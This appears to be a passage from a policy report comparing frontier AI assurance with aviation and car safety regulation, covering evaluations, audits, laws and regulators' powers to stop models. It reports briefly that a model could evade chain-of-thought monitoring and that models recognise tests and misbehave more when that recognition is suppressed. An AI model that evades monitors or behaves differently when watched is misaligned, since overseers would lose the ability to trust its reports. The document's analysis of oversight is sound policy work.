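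The chain of thought is currently one of the best places to look for such concealment, as long as it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its chain of thought, but it did so mainly in tests that instructed it to, so the finding shows an ability rather than an inclination. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

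OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI tells readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

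### Models that developers replace within months

If tests can't show how a model will behave in use, a long record of use might. Jetliners became predictable this way, but that required a stable design, and AI developers change their designs quickly. For example, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September.

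Still, developers often keep selling a model after a better one appears, and a popular model builds up operating experience far faster than an aircraft. At a million runs a day, a model in use for only seven weeks would complete 49 million runs. If nobody saw a particular kind of failure in those runs, the rule of three would put the rate of that failure below about one in 16 million runs.

Learning from a model's failures in use works only if somebody notices them quickly. If a model writes a program with a hidden flaw, the customer may not find it until the following year, when the developer may already have replaced the model twice. Situations that arise once a year, such as an election or a financial year-end, may never occur while a given model is in wide use. Its successor may have learned from different data by a different method, and no one has a good way to decide which parts of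 the old model's record still apply.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers adjust models and the software around them, and that users change how they use the models. They warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Can AI developers borrow high-reliability engineering?

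AI developers might copy engineers in other fields, who have to make things work the first time. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for doing so since at least 2021, when he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he proposed a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out how a model should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

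The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He did not build such things himself, but he describes how his colleagues did. They knew exactly what the device had to do and in what conditions. They calculated its performance from the tolerances of its parts. Then they ran tests that produced many measurements as well as a pass or a fail, and compared the measurements with the calculations. A mismatch would reveal something the calculations had left out.

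A solar probe's sensor worked in the Sun's atmosphere, although nobody could test it there beforehand. The engineers could trust it because they understood why it worked elsewhere. Behavioural evaluations of AI models don't provide that understanding. A tester can record thousands of passes and fails, but cannot independently calculate what the model should have done internally, and so has no sound basis for extending the results to new conditions.

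Byrnes's main argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. Jeff Bezos had no specification for Amazon in 1994, and could not have had one for its cloud computing business, because nobody had yet invented that kind of business. An AI that did the same job would be valuable because nobody could write down in advance what it should do. Byrnes still thinks high-reliability engineering is the bare minimum, partly because he expects AGI to get only one critical attempt, and he blames the companies for racing ahead without it. He says he doesn't know what such engineering would look like for AGI. Perhaps the specification would cover the system's motives instead of its actions.

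A long specification of what an AI must not do would help developers, testers and customers agree on what counts as a failure, which is a gap in current evaluations, even if it did nothing to make the model comply. Byrnes rejects the idea that developers only need to write such a specification. He argues that a clever system would find loopholes in the letter of any list, and that if it could reliably follow the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough. This seems to dismiss detailed lists too quickly, since courts and police need detailed laws even in a society where nearly everyone knows that stealing is wrong.

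One reader of the post noted that AI companies already write large specifications for their chatbots and that these grow as the models improve, which makes Byrnes's claim counterintuitive to people who judge by current trends. Another suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be extremely reliable there and still crash at high speed in cold rain.

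Another suggestion was to rely on redundancy. If 99.9% of the copies of a model in a data centre behave well, they could monitor one another, much as institutions work with imperfect people. But copies of one model have the same parameters, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others, just as the ash cloud stopped all four engines of the British Airways 747. Using models from different developers should help, but they are trained on much of the same text, so engineers would have to measure how often they fail together before relying on them to catch each other's failures.

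Achiam and Byrnes are partly discussing different products. Achiam's advice looks sound for a system that sorts insurance claims, because a developer can write down most of the correct behaviour and test it on real claims. Byrnes is more convincing when the work is very different from anything the developer could test. Companies now give models longer and more open-ended jobs, so his objection is more relevant to existing products than it would have been to the chatbots of a few years ago.

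### How aviation regulators treat neural networks

Aviation regulators have had to decide how to handle neural networks under much stricter rules. In about 2020, Mark Roboff, who chaired an industry committee on the subject, proposed a shortcut in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*. He suggested that examiners could assess a network by watching how it performs, without inspecting its internal workings, just as they assess pilots by watching them fly.

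Flight tests for pilots are a form of behavioural evaluation, and they work partly because examiners know how human skill carries over to new situations. A pilot who lands well in a crosswind at one airport can probably do so at another. Test results are harder to generalise for a neural network, which may fail on an input that looks to a person almost identical to one it handled correctly.

Regulators have been more cautious than Roboff hoped. The US regulator, the FAA, says on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance is not enough to establish that such systems are safe. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, compare the FAA's approach with that of the European regulator, EASA. Both agencies grade software by the severity of the consequences if it fails, with level A for functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe.

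EASA started by writing general guidance. At first it will accept neural networks only below the two highest levels, A and B, and only if the developer trained them beforehand on labelled examples. The developer must show how the training data match the conditions of use and quantify how well the network performs on new inputs. If the developer changes the hardware or software that runs the network, the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over.

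The FAA started from individual applications. Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the paper's three authors, wanted a small neural network to suggest the best cruising altitude to pilots. The company and the FAA chose this function because little could go wrong, since it belongs to level D and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. Collins still had to describe the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the network was not treated more leniently for being part of a larger system. The FAA will initially approve only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

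Both regulators are restoring the conditions that behavioural testing needs by defining the job narrowly, fixing the range of inputs, freezing the design and keeping a person between the network and the aircraft. These restrictions keep networks out of jobs where the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies, but they don't prove that a network could meet that target.

Progress towards the more demanding uses is slow. Roboff expected his committee to produce a workable standard by autumn 2022. By the time Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee was aiming for mid-2026 and had limited the first version to levels C and D, because its members could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE (2026), the European body writing the standard with the American organisation SAE, still listed it as under development in an annual report published that June. The FAA has also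 objected that the draft focuses on how developers build the network rather than how well the finished network performs.

In June 2026, EASA asked for comments on draft guidance that covers operations with no person present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions (EASA, 2026).

A frontier model would not meet most of these conditions. Its users can ask it anything, developers commonly train it partly by reinforcement learning, and its operating conditions would be nearly impossible to specify. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model that drafts emails would count as low-risk in an aircraft too. It fits better where companies let a model act by itself on systems that people depend on. In those cases, an aviation regulator would ask for evidence that AI developers can't yet supply.

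### How far can better methods narrow the gaps?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. If they succeeded completely, AI developers would have something like the mechanics that bridge builders use, and could predict a model's behaviour in untested conditions. The field is a long way from that, but it can already help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes internal patterns associated with recognising an artificial scenario. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

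Researchers can use an experiment like this to show that a good score depended partly on the model recognising the test, which they couldn't tell from the score alone. They still can't be sure that they have found every relevant pattern. Interpretability is therefore useful now for catching misleading evaluations, but much less useful for replacing them.

Hazard analysis instead examines the people and software around the model. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tries out Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that aviation and carmaking already use. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They map who or what controls each process, and what information comes back to the controller. For every control action, they then ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it wrongly, take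 it at the wrong time, continue it too long, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

Adding more questions to a behavioural evaluation would not reveal problems in how a company withdraws a model. Staff might fail to withdraw a faulty model because reports of trouble reach a team without the authority to act. They might withdraw a model by mistake and cut off a hospital that relies on it. They might also withdraw a faulty model three days late, or restore it before they have repaired it.

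The method starts from a short list of unacceptable outcomes, so it doesn't need a complete specification of good behaviour. Mylius reports that frontier AI companies describe using workshops and expert discussions to find hazards, but describe no systematic method. He also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the engineers made that judgement in hindsight, and the service was not a frontier model. The analysis also lists possible failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are. If the danger comes from an unknown tendency inside the model, analysts can plan for bad behaviour in general but can't tell whether it will happen.

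A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can draw on evaluations, interpretability findings and hazard analyses. In 2024, AISI published a template for one of the simplest kinds, which argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. The top claim might be that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The supporting claims would be that the test tasks cover the necessary skills, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and that the model still failed the tasks.

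Setting out the argument like this helps critics find the weak step. Anyone basing a safety case on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to state which of the three time horizons they used and defend that choice, though the choice would have been no easier to make. As models become more capable, developers will more often have to argue that a model won't do something dangerous because they can no longer argue that it can't. Evaluation awareness weakens evidence about what a model will do more than evidence about what it can do.

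A safety case can account more directly for how quickly models are replaced. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A developer could state in its safety case that the case lapses when the model is retrained, when it gains access to new tools or when customers start using it for a new kind of work. This would prevent the developer from relying on an old model's record without checking that it still applies. The developer would also have to repeat much of the safety work every few months, with each new model, under the same competitive pressure that tempts companies to shorten it.

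## Who must approve a product before it is used?

In the United States and the European Union, a developer can release a frontier AI model without a regulator's approval, while Boeing needs approval for a new airliner. An aviation regulator would refuse to certify a frontier model for critical work, because the developer could not supply the required evidence. But not all engineering industries require approval, and approval does not guarantee safety. Car companies in the United States sell new models without prior approval, and regulators approved the 737 MAX.

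### How an airliner gets its certificate

Type certification is a regulator's approval of a design before products built to it may be used. For a new American airliner it runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies to the FAA. The date of the application normally fixes which version of the safety rules the design has to meet.
2. The FAA lists the rules that apply. If the design has a feature that the rules never anticipated, the FAA writes an extra requirement for it, called a special condition.
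3. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA decides which of these demonstrations to examine itself.
4. The manufacturer does the work. Some rules are very concrete. A full load of passengers and crew, for instance, must be able to get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits.
5. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and the FAA issues the certificate once it accepts that the design meets every rule.

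A separate group at the FAA decides what extra training pilots need. The factory and each finished aircraft need approvals of their own.

The FAA does only part of the checking. It has long authorised some of the manufacturer's engineers to approve details of a design on its behalf, and under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, these engineers work in a unit that the company manages. Delegating makes sense partly because the people who know most about a new wing usually work for the firm that designed it. Regulators are also often short of staff while the technology keeps getting more complex, according to Meshkati and Philippe's 2019 commentary for the Belfer Center, which gives this as the reason the FAA delegated significant authority over the 737 MAX to Boeing.

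Manufacturers can also seek approval for a new model as a change to an old one. The 737 first received its type certificate in 1967, and Boeing obtained approval for the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. This practice fits the preference for stable designs that has made jetliners reliable, but someone has to decide how much has changed. Downer notes that regulators could demand far more scrutiny of new designs than of "light modifications", but could never perfectly define a light modification. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to describe changes as small.

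### What the FAA missed on the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose back down by moving part of the tail without a command from the pilots. In the version Boeing first described to the FAA, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two.

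In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from such a sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots of two aircraft lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA was poorly informed for several reasons. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements did not. The FAA had also delegated approval of a safety assessment that covered MCAS to Boeing's authorised engineers. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. Some of Boeing's authorised engineers knew about this result, but the committee found no sign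 that they had told the FAA.

Commercial pressure is easiest to see in the decisions about pilot training. Boeing wanted airlines to move pilots over from older 737s without expensive simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed them. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the software. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

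So the FAA failed partly because Boeing misled it and partly because it did not put together what its own staff knew. Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
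- The FAA approves the individual employees who do delegated checks, and managers who put improper pressure on them face penalties.

Congress kept delegation itself, which seems reasonable, since the same system had approved many airliners with excellent records. But if Downer is right that jetliners are reliable mainly because of long experience with a stable design, those records are only modest evidence that certification works.

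### Cars follow two different systems

A carmaker in the United States doesn't need a regulator to approve a new car's safety before selling it. The government writes safety standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The manufacturer does whatever testing it thinks necessary and attaches a label declaring that the car complies. This process is called self-certification. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys some cars from dealers and tests them.

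In the EU, the same company must first get type approval from a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A designated testing body tests sample cars or watches the manufacturer test them. Approval from one EU country is valid in all the others.

A single American car can fall under both systems, because the Environmental Protection Agency must certify its emissions before sale. Volkswagen got past both that agency and the European authorities with software that detected when a car was being tested, which shows that prior approval is weak protection against a manufacturer that games the test.

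Self-certification has a different weakness. A maker only has to declare that its product meets the standards that exist. When Ford put the Pinto on sale in 1970, no federal standard limited fuel leaks in a rear collision, so Ford could honestly certify the early Pintos as compliant. Such a standard came into force for 1977 models.

### What an AI developer must show before release

American rules for AI look more like American rules for cars than like anything in aviation. The table gives the position in December 2026.

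| Rule | Status | Approval before release? | Outside audit? | Disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No | No | Yes, much of it only to regulators and business customers |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | No | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, mainly to the regulator |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Yes, public |
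| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | Not required, but auditors are regulated | No new duty on developers to publish |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No | Yes, public and to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | No | Promised | Auditors report to the company's board |

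The EU asks for the most before release. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and all except the developers of some open-source models must keep technical documentation. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole EU market. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks it finds. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, in most cases by the time of release. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Once developers have sent the report, they don't have to wait for approval to release the model.

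California's SB 53 was the first of the three American state laws. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, but it gives government bodies power to verify their claims. The law is partly meant to produce evidence for better rules later, since legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed.

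New York's law is similar. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a developer must publish its report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object before launch. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, whereas carmakers have no such duty for their prototypes. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and help officials review companies' safety frameworks.

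Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027, and *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, puts the first annual independent audits in 2028. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before deployment, but none has passed.

California has passed two laws regulating AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains both. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the same matter at the audited company. SB 813 creates a higher, optional grade of state-approved auditor. A developer's main incentive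 to hire one is that a court may consider the audit if the developer is sued.

### The federal government asks for volunteers

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use a classified set of tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to be covered. They may then have access to those models for up to 30 days before the developer gives them to selected partners. A clause in the order prevents any of this from being read as a licensing requirement, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* connects that clause to the administration's concern for American competitiveness.

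This is the closest American law comes to having a regulator examine a frontier model before release. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive. But in September the government had still not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither side has to release the results or even say whether a company took part. Secrecy about cyber tests is defensible, since a published test could help attackers and would be easier to train for. But the secrecy also means that a customer learns much less from the review than an airline learns from a type certificate.

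Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord fits on one page and quotes Trump calling it "self-policing". The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for fixing any problems they find.

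This is a sensible outline of how a company might organise its safety work, and the board committee could matter if its members are prepared to delay a release. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. A company could therefore hire an undemanding auditor and still keep every promise in the accord. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves.

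American carmakers also vouch for their own products, but against standards that the government wrote. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks and then declare that they follow them, so in this respect frontier AI is regulated more loosely than aircraft or cars. California may change this. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations that the state set baseline standards and that independent testers check companies against them during training, development and deployment. The recommendations date from November 2026, and the legislature was not due to return until 7 December.

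### How much an auditor gets to see

The word "audit" can mean anything from a fortnight of queries to permanent access to a company's computers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make the difference explicit:

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model with safety filters on and off, some internal documents, a few interviews | Undisclosed models, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
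| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key models, samples of training logs, records of computing use, full safety cases, release decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
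| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They want AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, AAL-1 was already possible, and they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might follow in 2027 if somebody invested heavily in the necessary methods. They describe the cost figures as very uncertain, but cost alone doesn't look like an obstacle, since $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold, and the leading developers earn far more.

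An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, which is roughly how the FAA's training specialists treated Boeing's account of MCAS on the 737 MAX. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and might have found the simulator result, but only if it was in an area the auditor sampled. Auditors at this level still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Anyone who worries that an AI company might behave as Boeing did therefore has reason to want AAL-3, which was not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic went further than querying a model, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

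Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, whereas a type certificate covers one design. An AI developer keeps many versions of its models, and some have wider permissions inside the company than the public version has. An auditor could correctly find that the public version is well controlled without ever seeing a dangerous internal one. An audit that takes months also can't cover every model when new ones come out every few months, but a company's security, release rules and chain of command change more slowly.

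Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for a long period rather than visiting before a launch. In September, Newsom ordered California officials to study placing state-approved auditors on site at frontier companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could see a risky decision while the company is making it. Boeing's authorised engineers could do this too, but Boeing paid and managed them.

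Outside evaluators can also come under pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which reports the remark, also lists two remedies that California's experts suggested. The state could license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, or it could choose the auditor for each job. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay evaluators would probably do more for their independence than giving them a desk in the developer's office.

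### Can anyone certify a model without a standard?

When the FAA certifies an airliner, it checks the design against a long list of published rules. One objection to certifying frontier models is that no comparable list exists. Without an agreed test, an official would have to either approve every model or refuse on instinct.

The state of AI evaluation supports this objection. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it lacked rigour, and the researchers who spoke to NPR more than a year later were still dissatisfied. One of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents. A standard based on today's tests could give government backing to scores that don't predict behaviour, and developers would then train their models to pass those tests.

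Aviation regulators developed their standards gradually, though. The United States issued its first type certificate in 1927, when aircraft designers knew far less than they do now, and officials added rules after crashes. The FAA still writes special conditions for technology that its rules don't cover. It wrote some in 2007 for the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787, and the batteries still caught fire in 2013. So a regulator can set requirements for a new technology before experience has shown what they should be, but it may well get them wrong. The batteries were one part of a mostly familiar design, whereas a regulator setting requirements for a frontier model would be guessing about nearly the whole system.

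The objection is much weaker against audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, followed its own release rules, protected its model from theft and deployed the same version that it tested. None of these checks requires agreement on how safe a model should be. AB 1405 already calls for auditors to report whether a company kept to its internal safety standards. But a company can pass easily by promising little, so California's experts want the state to set a minimum. Officials could start with what people already know how to check, such as security and record-keeping, and add requirements for a model's behaviour as the tests improve.

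On present evidence, the lack of a standard is a good reason not to give frontier models anything like an aircraft type certificate, which would suggest a confidence that nobody has, but it doesn't justify leaving audits voluntary. Even an aviation-style approval process would depend on what the developer told the examiners, and a developer that expected to fall months behind a rival would have much the same reason to play down a late change as Boeing had with MCAS.

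## Who can stop a dangerous product, and how strong are the regulators?

The FAA approved the 737 MAX with a dangerous fault, but it also had the power to ground the aircraft. It did so on 13 March 2019, and American airlines could not carry passengers on a MAX for the next 20 months. This power matters even more for frontier AI, because developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so the public depends on somebody being able to stop a dangerous one after its release.

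### Grounding an aircraft

The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft of a given design. Manufacturers and airlines must report serious faults to the agency. If FAA engineers conclude that a fault is unsafe and likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, the agency normally proposes a directive, takes public comments and sets a deadline for the work. In an emergency it skips the comments and can forbid flight until the work is done.

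The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. Within three weeks it had approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed the inspection. Airlines knew why their aircraft were grounded and what would return them to service.

The FAA doesn't always act this fast. After the first MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

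### Recalling a car

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has less power over cars. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and then repair the cars for free. If NHTSA suspects a defect that the maker hasn't reported, it collects complaints, demands documents and tests cars, then asks for a recall. Most makers agree. If one refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting and order the recall, but the maker can challenge the order in court, where the agency has to prove the defect.

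Even after a successful recall, owners may go on driving the cars, and many never bring them in for repair. NHTSA made an initial finding against the Pinto in May 1978, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars the following month, nearly eight years after the model went on sale.

Software updates have made the repair itself much quicker. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their driver-assistance system, and updated most of them over the air. NHTSA had been investigating the system for more than two years by then. When a company can repair every copy in days, most of the delay comes from deciding that a repair is needed.

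### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It acts through its AI Office, and its powers increase in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic one.
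4. It can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The AI Office began with the mildest of these powers, formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. In law, the Commission's power to withdraw a model resembles the FAA's power to ground aircraft, but manufacturers know the FAA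 will use its power because it has already grounded several types of aircraft.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

The US government forced a frontier model out of use before the EU had the power to do so. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no easy way to separate foreign users from American ones at that scale, according to S&P Global (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

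The government was concerned that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

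The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but never its parameters or source code, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply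 that a rival can copy some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on many of Fable's answers. But the rules don't treat sharing the machine-readable version of a program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. One company sued on 23 June, making a similar argument about what counts as a release.

The Fable order took effect about as fast as an aircraft grounding, but other developers learned much less from it. When the controls ended, neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Other developers therefore can't tell how weak their safeguards would have to be to prompt a similar order. Export law is also poorly suited to safety because it governs who receives a product and where, so it offers little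 protection against a model that harms Americans at home.

The letter has nevertheless given the government influence over other companies. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review of new models. The review is therefore less voluntary than the executive order behind it suggests.

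### Other powers in Washington and London

No US federal agency has a general power to order an unsafe model off the market. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies agree to share. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) works the same way and can't order a developer to withdraw a model. US state authorities can enforce their own AI laws, but mostly by seeking fines for breaches of disclosure and safety duties.

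Two American initiatives could lead to stronger powers for regulators. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). So far his group can only advise, and Democrats quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* doubt that it can produce lasting protections without authority from Congress.

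### Staff, money and access

The aviation regulator is far larger than any of the AI bodies. The EU staff figures below come from a Commission vice-president's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The American and British figures are approximate and date from 2024 to 2026.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it demand company information? | Can it stop a product? |
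|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, aviation safety branch | More than 7,000 | About $1.8 billion | Yes | Yes |
| NHTSA | Several hundred | More than $1 billion, about half of it for grants to states | Yes | It can order a recall, but owners may keep driving |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
| CAISI | A few dozen | About $10 million | No | No |
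| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million | No | No |

The EU figures vary a little. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. On either count, the unit is small for its task. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

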